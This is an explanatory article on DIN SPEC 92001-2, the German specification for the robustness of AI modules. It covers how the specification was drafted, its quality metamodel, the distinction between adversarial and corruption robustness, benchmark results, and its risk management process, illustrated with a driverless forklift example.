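# DIN SPEC 92001-2: the German robustness requirements for AI modules

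## What DIN SPEC 92001-2 is and how it builds on Part 1

DIN SPEC 92001-2 is a German technical specification on the robustness of artificial intelligence (AI) modules, meaning their ability to keep performing when something disturbs their inputs or conditions. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, published it in December 2020 as the second part of a series on AI quality. Its 53 technical requirements cover both deliberate attacks and natural disturbances such as signal noise. The series is for companies in every sector, according to the abstract in *DIN SPEC 92001-2*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

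Following the specification is voluntary. Technical standards are usually not legally binding, but *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a review of standards for AI in the workplace, describes two ways they can acquire legal weight. If a manufacturer fully applies a "harmonised" standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of EU law. In German law, complying with standards can also help a manufacturer when a court assesses liability, because the law refers to yardsticks such as the "generally accepted rules of technology" and the "state of the art".

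A DIN SPEC is a national document, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity. Its value in a liability case is also less certain than a full standard's because of how DIN SPECs are developed.

### The PAS procedure

Part 2 was written under DIN's PAS (publicly available specification) procedure, a fast route to publication. The steps described here follow DIN (2024), which is later than Part 2, so details may have differed at the time. Anyone may propose a DIN SPEC, including a single company or research institute. DIN first checks whether existing or planned standards already cover the subject, and it looks more closely if the project affects safety or environmental protection. DIN and the initiator then agree on a business plan, which stays on DIN's website for four weeks so that anyone can comment or ask to take part. At a kick-off meeting, the interested parties adopt the plan and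 form a consortium, a temporary committee that lasts only as long as the project.

A consortium can have as few as three members, who must come from different organisations but need not represent different interests. Members share the costs equally. Each organisation has one vote, and a simple majority can approve the final text. The foreword lists as authors only the members who voted for publication. DIN checks that the text fits the scope in the business plan. Its publishing house, DIN Media, offers the document as a free download.

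A full DIN standard takes longer to make, as DIN explains in its account of the process. The main differences are these:

| | DIN SPEC (PAS) | Full DIN standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A temporary consortium of at least three organisations | A DIN committee open to all stakeholders, including consumers, public authorities and testing bodies |
| Agreement needed | Simple majority | Consensus |
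| Draft for public comment | Optional | Required |
| Review | Within three years, with a limit of six years per edition | At least every five years |

A DIN SPEC can later become the basis of a full standard. If DIN publishes a standard on the same subject in the meantime, it must withdraw the DIN SPEC or remove any contradiction.

Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) has criticized the speed of the procedure. KAN (2024) argues that a standard gets its legitimacy from rules on who sits on the committee, how stakeholders take part and who approves the result. Those rules do not fully apply to DIN SPECs. KAN accepts the faster route for fast-moving fields such as IT, but wants full standards wherever a document could affect the safety of people at work.

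KAN's position concerns DIN SPECs in general, but it matters for the 92001 series because the series covers AI modules whose failure could injure someone. A robustness requirement for a factory robot, for example, is hard to separate from a safety requirement. KAN also discusses a related type of document from VDE, the German electrotechnical association, which can count as generally acknowledged good practice if stakeholders took part and the public could comment on a draft. A consortium can finish a DIN SPEC without a balanced group of stakeholders or a public draft, so a court has less reason to treat the text as the settled view of a profession.

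Companies may nevertheless find a DIN SPEC useful. It gives an engineering team a free, ready-made set of requirements, and a supplier can cite it when a customer asks how the supplier tested its product. DIN's *Robust AI*, a two-page case study on Part 2, presents the specification as a practical way to manage AI risks. DIN promotes DIN SPECs as "effective marketing instruments" that benefit from the reputation of its brand. Writing one also gives organisations a chance to shape a later standard.

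### Who wrote Part 2

The German start-up neurocat, which tests AI systems, initiated both Part 1 and Part 2. According to *More security for artificial intelligence*, an undated profile from the Berlin technology park Adlershof, the company analysed the robustness of self-learning systems, had one of the world's three largest carmakers as a customer and campaigned for a DIN standard on AI security. Its managing director, Stephan Hinze, also wanted to develop a quality seal for AI. Because neurocat sells tests, it has an obvious interest in testable requirements, although it was only one of many members of the consortium.

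DIN names twenty participants. Those from industry include Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary and the forklift manufacturer STILL. The research institutions include the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Tübingen. TÜV Süd Auto Service brought experience of inspection and certification, and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung also took part. All but the engineering company IABG had also worked on Part 1.

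The group took eight months to write Part 1 and 18 to write Part 2, which is long for a procedure that DIN advertises as taking a few months. Part 2 is 43 pages long, according to the publisher's record in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It is in English and free to download.

The catalogue entry from DIN (2020) still listed Part 2 as "current" in March 2026. Under the 2024 rules, an edition can last at most six years, and Part 2 reaches that limit in December 2026. DIN must then ask the consortium whether to revise the document, use it as the basis for a standard or withdraw it. Confirming it for another term is no longer an option. The limit does not seem to take effect automatically, since Part 1 reached it in April 2025 and DIN still listed that document as current in January 2026. DIN's *PAS Procedure*, a shorter web summary, mentions yearly reviews after the third year but no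 six-year limit.

### The quality metamodel of Part 1

Part 1 appeared in April 2019 and has 23 pages, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). DIN presented it in time for the Hanover Fair, a large industrial trade show. DIN's press release, *Ensuring AI quality*, linked Part 1 to the German government's AI strategy of November 2018, which had made standard-setting one of twelve fields of action. In the same release, Hinze said that AI needed its own treatment because its decisions depend on highly complex mathematical models. An expert can read the source code of conventional software and assess the rules by which it decides, but this is difficult or impossible with AI.

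The core of Part 1 is a "quality metamodel". A quality model for a particular product lists the things to evaluate, the qualities they should have and the metrics for measuring those qualities. A metamodel supplies the categories that a company can use to build such a list for its own product. Hinze called the metamodel "universally valid", since the consortium did not tie it to any one application of AI.

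To illustrate the categories, suppose a driverless forklift in a warehouse has an AI module that labels each camera image as "person ahead" or "path clear".

According to its contents list, DIN (2019) begins the metamodel itself with the relation between an AI module and the software system around it. On the forklift, the image classifier is the module, and the system also includes the software that plans routes and applies the brakes. A wrong label causes harm only through this other software, and a second sensor could prevent that harm. A company therefore has to consider the module's place in the system when judging its quality.

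A module is **high-risk** if its use has implications for safety, security, privacy or ethics, and **low-risk** if it has none. The forklift module is high-risk because someone it fails to detect could be injured. A similar classifier that sorts photographs for a product catalogue would normally be low-risk, and DIN gives automatic classification of text and images as an example of a harmless use. The risk class determines how strictly a company must follow the quality requirements. For high-risk modules, deviations are forbidden or must be justified, while the recommendations for low-risk modules are less strict.

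The English case study on Part 1, DIN's *Ensuring AI quality*, mistakenly reverses the rule for high-risk modules. It states that deviations are "either permitted or require appropriate justification", but the German original, DIN's *KI-Qualität sichern*, has "nicht gestattet" (not permitted), and the English press release matches the German. The division into risk classes is also rather coarse. It puts a module that handles personal data in the same high-risk class as one that steers a heavy vehicle, although the possible harm is very different.

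Four components affect a module's quality: environment, platform, data and model. The forklift's environment is the warehouse, with its lighting, dust and passing workers. The data are the images the module learned from and those it receives on the job, and the model is the trained neural network that turns an image into a label. The platform is presumably the computer and software that run the model, but the term is less settled than the other three. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) cited the "platform view" of DIN SPEC 92001 as an example of a category without a clear definition.

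Siebert and colleagues, who worked at the Fraunhofer institute IESE, at Fujitsu and at Nanzan University in Japan, built a more detailed scheme around a module that sorts purchase orders at Fujitsu. In place of a platform they use two categories, one for how the system's components fit together and one for the hardware and software libraries that implement it. They also separate the data used in development from the data a module receives at runtime. This distinction matters for the forklift because a company's training images can be flawless and still look nothing like the warehouse on a winter evening.

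The consortium covered a module's life cycle, from conceptualisation through development, use and operation to termination. For this it relied heavily on ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2017, an international standard for system and software development, according to the abstract in OECD's *DIN SPEC 92001-1*. The forklift's manufacturer would decide during conceptualisation which people and situations the module must recognise, then collect images and train the model during development. During operation, the manufacturer would watch for errors, and at termination it would take the module out of service in an orderly way.

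Different qualities matter at different stages of the life cycle. DIN gives the example of bias, which developers need to prevent mainly during conception and development. Other problems appear only later. Siebert and colleagues point out that the quality of a machine-learning component declines when the context it was built for changes. New lighting in the warehouse could be enough, even if the code stays the same. Part 1 also recommends managing risk along the whole life cycle, according to the summary in *DIN SPEC 92001-1* from StandICT.eu, a European project on information technology standards.

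The consortium grouped the goals of quality assurance under three pillars: functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. On the forklift, functionality and performance concern whether the module finds people reliably and quickly enough under normal conditions. Robustness concerns whether it still finds them when dust covers the lens or when someone wears a pattern designed to fool it. Comprehensibility concerns whether an engineer can work out why the module gave a particular label. A good result on one pillar does not guarantee a good result on another. A model can score very well on clean test images and still fail after a small change to its input, and DIN gives this sensitivity as its reason for devoting Part 2 to robustness.

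### What Part 2 takes over and what it adds

Part 2 was originally going to be broader. In 2019, the press release and the case study on Part 1 both announced it under the title "Quality Requirements", and said it would set out specific requirements for AI quality in general. The version published in December 2020 covers only robustness, one of the three pillars. DIN's case study on Part 2 does not explain the change.

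In August 2023, DIN added a third part, a 24-page guide to methods for making AI models explainable at every stage of their life cycle. It covers the comprehensibility pillar but is expressly not a requirements specification, according to the scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023).

Of the three parts, Part 2 is the one that turns a pillar of the metamodel into detailed requirements. It takes its structure from Part 1. The contents list from DIN (2020) shows a clause 4, "AI Quality Metamodel", which restates in about two pages what fills about eight in Part 1. The requirements follow the order of that metamodel and apply to all phases of the life cycle. Part 2 also keeps the idea of risk classes and advises developers and operators to sort their modules into risk categories and match their robustness work to the category.

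Clause 3 of Part 2 adds separate sets of terms for adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs optimised to make a module fail, and corruption robustness, which concerns noise, outliers and shifts in the data. Clause 5, by far the longest at 28 pages, expands Part 1's general recommendation on risk management into a step-by-step process with requirements. Some of these requirements apply to robustness as a whole, with another twelve pages on adversarial robustness and nine on corruption robustness. The document ends with a short clause of implementation guidelines.

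## Adversarial robustness and corruption robustness

Clause 3 separates the two kinds of robustness by whether anyone designed the disturbance to make the module fail. An adversarial example is an input optimised for this purpose. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports the specification's definitions and describes corruption robustness as "optimization-free".

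### What corruption robustness covers

Noise is the simplest case of corruption. On the driverless forklift, it could be grain in a dim camera image or interference from a failing cable. DIN's contents list also has separate headings for dataset shift and sample selection bias under corruption robustness.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a module was developed on and the data it receives in use. New lighting in the forklift's warehouse would be an example.

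Sample selection bias, in its usual statistical sense, arises when data collection makes some cases more likely to be included than others. If the developers photographed only the day shift, the forklift has learned little about the night shift. The sample misrepresented the warehouse from the start, and the warehouse has not changed since.

The consortium also placed spatial robustness under corruption robustness. Wang and colleagues describe it as the ability to handle geometric transformations such as translation and rotation. A knock that tilts a forklift's camera by a few degrees would test this ability. The placement is a convention, because an attacker can also search for an angle at which the module fails, and a rotation chosen that way fits better under adversarial robustness.

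Engineers often use the term "corner cases" for rare or extreme inputs that development data cover poorly, such as a worker lying behind a pallet in low sunlight. The specification's headings do not use the term. The closest wording in DIN's abstract is "data outliers", which it lists under corruption robustness. Corner cases belong there if they arise naturally, although many involve no noise and are closer to sample selection bias. They are easy to miss in testing because a situation that makes up one image in 100,000 hardly affects an average score.

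### Security and safety

According to Wang and colleagues, the specification treats adversarial robustness as a security concern and corruption robustness as a safety concern. This is because an attack involves an active opponent who can study the module, adapt to its defences and try again, while corruption, such as dust on a lens, does not.

Test results are more useful for predicting failures from corruption than failures from attacks. If the forklift misses a person in one of every 10,000 dusty images, its manufacturer can combine that rate with how often the lens gets dusty to estimate how often the forklift will fail. Such a rate helps little in predicting attacks, because an attacker needs to find only one failing input and can reuse it. A result against attacks can also become outdated if someone invents a stronger attack.

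*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, makes a similar distinction between robustness to malicious attacks and robustness to natural variations such as sensor noise. A team using it can leave out adversarial robustness if they can argue that attacks are irrelevant to the use and experts in safety, AI and the application approve the argument. A later DIN SPEC, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (DIN Media, 2025), covers only "non-adversarial performance degradations".

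The labels describe the cause of a failure but indicate little about the harm, since an attack on the forklift could injure someone just as dust could. Leaving attacks to the security team is therefore reasonable only if that team tests for them. Wang and colleagues also found that researchers often treat robustness and security as equivalent, so a paper on "robustness" may cover only attacks.

### Worst-case and average accuracy

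The two kinds of robustness call for different measurements. Let f be a classifier and x an input whose correct label is y. For adversarial robustness, the tester sets a maximum size ε for the change δ that an attacker may make:

Worst-case accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε )

P is the probability over inputs from the normal data, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single value, such as one colour value of one pixel. The classifier counts as correct on an input only if no permitted change makes it wrong.

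For corruption robustness, the tester draws a corruption c at random from a collection C, for example different strengths of blur:

Average accuracy = P( f(c(x)) = y ), with c drawn at random from C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposed this second measure and contrasted it with the worst-case one. Read literally, the paper's worst-case formula applies the same change to all inputs. The version above lets the attacker choose a new change for each input, which is the more usual practice.

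An example shows how much the results can differ. A linear classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and outputs "person ahead" if the total is positive. For one image, the total is 0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006. Together, the changes lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, so the answer becomes "path clear".

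If every input again changes by 0.06 but with a random sign, most of the effects cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change is √100 × 0.006 = 0.06, so the score typically stays between 0.44 and 0.56. The decision flips only if at least 92 of the 100 changes go in the harmful direction, which has a probability of about one in six billion billion. At this size of disturbance, the image counts as a failure in the worst-case measure and as a practically certain success in the average one.

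The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the worst-case effect grows in proportion to that number, while the random effect grows only with its square root. The worst-case effect is 10 times the random effect with 100 inputs, and about 55 times with the 3,072 values of a small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of test pictures.

Average accuracy is also difficult to measure, because someone has to choose the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark called ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet. The set of corruptions is meant to approximate how often they occur in reality, but the benchmark score weights every type equally. An indoor forklift won't be driven in snow, so its manufacturer would need a different mix.

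The benchmark showed that advances in image recognition had done little to improve robustness itself. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the later ResNet-50, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Errors on corrupted images fell to about 77% of AlexNet's level. But the increase in errors from clean to corrupted images was 105% of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 did better mainly because it started from a lower error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested small everyday changes across image sequences, including shifts and rotations. When an image gradually changed in scale, a ResNet-18 network changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

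### How the two kinds are linked

Although the measures differ so much, errors in random noise can reveal how exposed a model is to attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the linear case. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of σ on each input value makes a linear classifier wrong at a rate μ. The straight-line distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

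d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a 3,072-value image lies much further from the original, at a distance of about 5.54. A classifier that fails on 1% of these noisy images must therefore also have an error more than 20 times closer to the clean image, where an attacker can look for it.

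Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Computing the distance to the nearest error exactly is infeasible, so they estimated it with an attack algorithm and compared the result with the linear formula's prediction. The two were close for most images. They concluded that adversarial errors are about as near as the models' performance in noise would suggest.

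Two ways of making a model more robust are adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and noise training, which adds random noise. In a comparison, each method improved robustness to attacks and raised average accuracy on the corruption benchmark, but both made the models much worse on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast changes, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary model.

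Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence can also improve corruption robustness. One defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a model's answers flip 41% less often under everyday changes to its input. Ford and colleagues tested several other failed defences and found that they did not help even against random noise, so a noise test is an easy way to expose a defence that does not work.

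These results support keeping separate requirements for adversarial and corruption robustness, because a model that resists attacks may still fail in fog. A model that often fails in noise, however, is unlikely to be secure against attacks.

### A measure of corruption robustness for machine safety

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) cites DIN SPEC 92001-2 and two research papers for the need to distinguish adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. The researchers, from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the University of Stuttgart, leave out adversarial robustness because they see it as mainly a security concern, whereas risk assessment for machinery requires the probability of a failure.

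The MSCR metric tests a classifier with noise limited by the dataset itself. The test needs enough noise to be informative, but too much can make an image unrecognisable even to a perfect classifier. The limit is therefore set at half the distance between the two closest data points with different labels. Noise below this limit cannot move points from different classes to the same place, so a perfect classifier could in theory still get every noisy point right. MSCR is the change in accuracy from clean to noisy data, divided by the clean accuracy. A value of −10% would mean that the classifier loses a tenth of its accuracy to noise that it could in principle withstand.

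On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 27 of the 255 steps in each colour value. They trained a neural network with different amounts of random noise, repeated each experiment 20 times and averaged the results:

| Maximum noise in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.03 | 91.3% | 74.1% | −18.8% |
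| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |

A network trained without noise lost over a third of its accuracy. Training with noise of up to 0.07 removed almost all of that loss but lowered accuracy on clean images by three percentage points. The value in the last row can be positive because noise sometimes moves a misclassified image across the decision boundary into the correct class.

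Small amounts of training noise may cause no loss of clean accuracy. On a simple dataset with two input values, Siedel and colleagues used such noise to raise the clean accuracy of another type of classifier from 99.53% to 99.78%, which more than halved its errors. The corresponding gain on CIFAR-10, from 91.7% to 91.9%, was not statistically significant.

The paper calls its noise limit a "corner case" distance. Engineers use "corner case" for rare situations, but here it means a boundary value in a calculation. The paper reports nothing special about performance at that limit and recommends testing with the actual corruptions of an application where these are known. For the forklift, that would mean testing with dust and motion blur before uniform noise on every pixel.

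A follow-up paper, *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023), supports this advice. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training with one type of noise reduced the average error on a broad set of corruptions from 51.3% to 47.7%. But when they excluded noise corruptions from the test, leaving effects such as blur and weather, the same training raised the error slightly, from 46.2% to 47.0%. Training with a mixture of noise types lowered it to 41.8%. Robustness to one corruption is thus weak evidence of robustness to another, even within the same category of the specification.

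### Where models stand now

Image classifiers remain vulnerable to attack even when trained to resist it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 hardened models, published up to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The 30 ImageNet models classified an average of 73.1% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, their average accuracy fell to 46.7%, although the attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 of 255 steps. Hardening also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images, which was on average 8.5 points below that of ordinary models with matching architectures.

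*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports similar results in new tests, from November 2026, of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The accuracy of one of the better models dropped from 79.1% on clean images to 53.1% under AutoAttack.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how natural corruption affects 11 openly available vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. It applied 133 image changes to two sets of questions. On the set that depends more on seeing the image, the nine models in the main comparison had clean accuracies between 85% and 91%. Most mild corruptions lowered accuracy by one percentage point or less, but mild glass blur lowered it by about 8 points on average. A strong reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, lowered it by only 1.6 points.

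The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from geometric distortion. Turning the image upside down caused a larger loss than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest strength. Spatial robustness is still a weak point. The test also showed that a corruption that looks more severe is not necessarily harder for a model, so an engineer cannot pick test cases by eye.

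Average accuracy can hide a loss of reliability. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 such models and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making predictions less reliable. Some wrong answers happened to become right, while the models lost confidence in answers that stayed right.

### Cases near the boundary

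Sensor wear fits the corruption category well because no attacker causes it, and Wang and colleagues name hardware deterioration as a natural cause of corruption. As a camera ages, its images also differ more from those the module was developed on, which is a form of dataset shift. But wear can make an attack easier, and testing attacks only on a new camera would miss this. In the linear example, an attacker has to change each input by just over 0.05 to flip a score of 0.5. If wear has already reduced the score to 0.2, just over 0.02 is enough.

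A sticker on a road sign is harder to classify. The University of Birmingham's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* lists it with worn lane markings and dust on a lens as a trivial change that could mislead a vehicle. The sticker is adversarial if an attacker computed its pattern to keep the model from recognising a stop sign, but corruption if someone stuck an advertisement there without thinking about cars. A vandal who wants to confuse cars but has not computed a pattern falls between the two. The vehicle's manufacturer has to consider all three cases and can test both random and optimised stickers.

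An unaltered image can also serve as an attack. Ford and colleagues show a noisy picture that a model labelled "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, then "submarine" after ordinary JPEG compression. Nobody had tampered with the picture, so this is a corruption failure. But if an opponent searches thousands of ordinary photographs for one that the model gets wrong and submits it, that is a security problem, and neither formula covers it. The photograph has no small change δ to measure, and average accuracy is calculated as if nobody were selecting the failures.

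Malicious text given to a language model involves an opponent, but it only partly fits the definition of an adversarial example. An attacker may use an algorithm to search for a string of characters that defeats the model's safeguards, which is optimisation in the specification's sense. Saxena and colleagues point to similar attacks with images. Many attackers, however, write persuasive instructions by hand. The worst-case formula is also difficult to apply, because the "size" of a change to a text has no obvious limit and there is often no single correct answer y. A tester must first decide what the attacker may write and which responses count as failures, and those decisions belong in a threat model.

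## The 53 requirements and the risk process that orders them

Clause 5 of the specification makes the threat model one step in a risk management process. After some general requirements, the clause covers the same five steps twice, first for adversarial robustness and then for corruption robustness.

DIN's contents list and the summary in its case study give the order of the steps and their general purpose, but not the wording of the 53 requirements. Other work on robustness testing shows more concretely what a company has to decide, do and record at each step.

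| Step | What the company works out | Pages on attacks | Pages on corruption | Closest step in ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | What it is assessing and what counts as good enough | Under 1 | Under 1 | Scope, context and criteria |
| Threat model analysis | Which attacks or disturbances to expect | 2 | 2 | Risk identification |
| Likelihood and impact analysis | How probable they are and what harm they could do | 5 | 3 | Risk analysis |
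| Robustness evaluation | How well the module copes in tests | 2 | 2 | Risk analysis and risk evaluation |
| Mitigations | What to change | 3 | 2 | Risk treatment |

The page counts are approximate, since DIN lists only the page on which each step starts.

### Comparison with ISO 31000

The process closely resembles the one in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation, which DIN (2018) publishes as DIN ISO 31000. A company following that standard sets the scope, context and criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, and finally treats them. The first step has the same name in both documents, so the consortium very likely worked from ISO 31000. However, neither DIN's summary of Part 2 nor its list of documents referenced in Part 1 mentions the standard.

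The word "evaluation" means something different in each process. In ISO 31000, evaluating a risk means comparing it with the criteria and deciding whether to act. DIN describes the robustness evaluation in Part 2 as empirical, so it involves measuring how the module performs, and the company still has to decide what to do about the result.

Part 2 describes the last step of its risk process only as risk reduction. ISO 31000 also lets a company avoid a risk by giving up the activity, share it through insurance or a contract, or knowingly accept it. If a module keeps failing in the dark, for example, the best response may be to avoid using it there.

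Throughout an ISO 31000 process, an organization consults the people affected, monitors and reviews the results, and keeps records. Clause 5 has no separate headings for these activities, although its three-page overview of risk management may cover them.

### Setting the scope and the pass mark

The general part of clause 5 is about six pages long. Besides the overview, it has headings for scope, context and criteria and for general goals and objectives. The scope step is repeated for each kind of robustness but takes less than a page each time, so most scope decisions presumably belong in the general part.

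According to DIN, organisations must develop general requirements for their own AI risks in this step. The company that develops or operates the module therefore sets the pass mark. The German version of the summary, DIN's *Widerstandsfähige KI*, also uses "müssen" (must), so a company cannot skip the step and rely on a figure from DIN.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) write in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that such a requirement has to specify the model or system under test, the expected behaviour, the conditions and an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum accuracy. They call the resulting statement a "robustness claim".

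The driverless forklift can serve as an example, with invented figures. Its manufacturer decides that the camera module must recognise people up to six metres away. The module must correctly label at least 99% of the test images that show a person when conditions are normal, and at least 97% under each disturbance the manufacturer expects. The manufacturer also limits false alarms, because a module that always reported a person would otherwise get a perfect score. The manufacturer records these figures and its reasons before testing, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit the results.

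Two manufacturers can follow the same process and choose different pass marks, so a customer comparing their products needs to know those marks and the test conditions as well as the results.

The company must also decide which disturbances the module should handle and which it only needs to detect. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, treats these as separate risks. Robustness covers small disturbances that an application should normally handle without error. Inputs that the application cannot process meaningfully, or can process only at an unacceptable risk, belong under "intercepting errors at model level". The forklift's module should handle a dim aisle, but in a blackout it only needs to report that its input is unusable.

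DIN/TS 92004, a later technical specification on AI risks (2024), also has separate headings for these two subjects. Part 2 has no heading for intercepting errors, so its users have to separate the two subjects themselves.

### Threat models with and without an attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker can know about the system and do to it. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish several levels of access for auditors, two of which are also commonly used to describe attackers. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to the module and observe its answers. White-box access also reveals the model's weights and intermediate calculations, which makes it much easier to optimise a disturbance.

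The forklift's manufacturer assumes that outsiders cannot copy the model or reach the camera's data connection, but that someone in the warehouse could wear or put up a printed pattern. It records the reason for each assumption, because one stolen copy of the model would give an attacker white-box access.

Clause 5 also has a threat model step for corruption. Corruption from sources such as dust or darkness involves no attacker with knowledge or aims to describe, so the threat model is in effect a list of expected disturbances, with their causes and strengths. To study natural disturbances, a team first needs a proper model of the operating environment, as *Landscape of AI safety concerns* points out in an example about a module that detects tracks.

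The manufacturer therefore measures the light in the customer's warehouse and checks how much the camera image blurs as the forklift drives over joints in the floor. Its list contains low light down to 20 lux, motion blur of up to eight pixels, and both together. The combination is on the list because the camera needs longer exposure times in dim aisles, which make blur worse.

No company can test every possible disturbance. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal that teams with limited resources concentrate on specific disturbances in specific risk scenarios instead of trying to verify robustness against all small changes. This suits the forklift, but the tests will miss any disturbance that nobody thought to list, so the list needs updating when operators report near misses.

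### Estimating likelihood and impact

Siedel and colleagues explain that the risk assessments European law requires for machinery combine the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. The forklift's manufacturer rates the severity of missing a person as high because the forklift could seriously injure them, whereas a false alarm only stops the vehicle.

The manufacturer can estimate the probabilities of corruption from its measurements. It finds normal conditions during 80% of operating time, low light alone during 10%, blur alone during 8% and both together during 2%.

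The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate. It depends on who would benefit, what resources the attack would take and whether they have already found a method that works. A warehouse with no recorded attacks may not have attracted an attacker yet. This may be why the step covers attacks in about five pages and corruption in only three. The manufacturer uses rough levels instead of percentages. It rates a printed pattern as unlikely, since an attacker who wore one would be in danger, but it does not rule out a prank.

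Likelihood and impact come before testing in clause 5, so at this point the company knows how often low light occurs but not how often the module fails in it. It needs both to calculate the overall probability of missing a person in an image:

P(miss) = Σ P(condition) × P(miss | condition)

The sum covers every condition on the list. The manufacturer has now estimated the first factor for each, and the robustness evaluation supplies the second. If a company never revisited its risk estimate after testing, the estimate would remain a guess.

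### Testing in digital, simulated and physical environments

DIN advises companies to carry out the steps in digital, simulated or physical environments, or a combination, depending on where they develop and use the module. The choice of environment matters most for the robustness evaluation.

In a digital test, software alters stored images. A tester can produce thousands of images with exact amounts of blur, but the forklift never has to react to them. A simulation places a virtual forklift in a virtual warehouse, so the tester can also see whether it brakes in time. But simulated images may look different from real ones, which is itself a dataset shift. In a physical test, a real forklift approaches a dummy in a dim aisle. This test is the most realistic, but also the slowest and most expensive.

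Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can come from interactions between components, so testing the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system. On the forklift, the module might recognise a person correctly but too late for the brakes, and a digital test of single images would count this as a success.

The right environment for testing attacks depends on the threat model. Altering individual pixels in a stored image is realistic only if an attacker can reach the camera's data. The manufacturer has ruled out such access, so it tests printed patterns from different distances and angles.

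For corruption, it first blurs and darkens stored images at five strengths, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for their benchmark, up to the limits in its threat model. It then checks fewer cases in a real aisle. With 2,000 images of people per condition, the module finds 99.4% of people in normal conditions, the only ones in which it passes. At the highest strengths, it finds 96.1% with blur, 91.5% in low light and 84.0% with both.

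If people appear equally often in all conditions, the overall miss rate is:

0.80 × 0.6% + 0.08 × 3.9% + 0.10 × 8.5% + 0.02 × 16.0% ≈ 2.0%

The disturbances take up a fifth of the operating time but cause about three-quarters of the misses. The result is a miss rate per image, not an accident rate, because the camera takes many images and the forklift also has a laser scanner. But the manufacturer cannot multiply the miss rates of successive images as if they were independent, because a person the module misses in a dim aisle is likely to be just as hard to see a moment later.

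Testers need a different kind of result for attacks. Let r be the size of the smallest change that makes the module fail on a given image. Exact values are usually out of reach, but testers can enclose r between two bounds:

v ≤ r ≤ a

Here a is the size of the smallest change that has made an attack succeed, and v is the largest size for which a mathematical proof has ruled out failure. Wang and colleagues associate attack tests with the upper bound and formal verification with the lower one. For the linear classifier with a score of 0.5, an attack with changes of 0.06 succeeded, so a = 0.06. Changes below 0.05 cannot flip the answer, so v = 0.05.

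Such proofs require a lot of computing power for large neural networks, and many companies will have only attack results. A failed attack gives neither bound, because a better one might succeed. The company should therefore record which attacks it tried and how much computing time it allowed them.

### Mitigations and retesting

DIN describes mitigation as targeted risk reduction based on the test results, such as defences against attacks and measures to strengthen robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues list several techniques from earlier research. Engineers can clean their data and add examples with realistic disturbances. To resist attacks, they can use adversarial training or robust optimisation, which trains a model to keep its worst error small when its inputs change by up to a fixed amount. Training for one kind of robustness may not improve the other, so a company usually needs separate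 mitigations for the two halves of clause 5.

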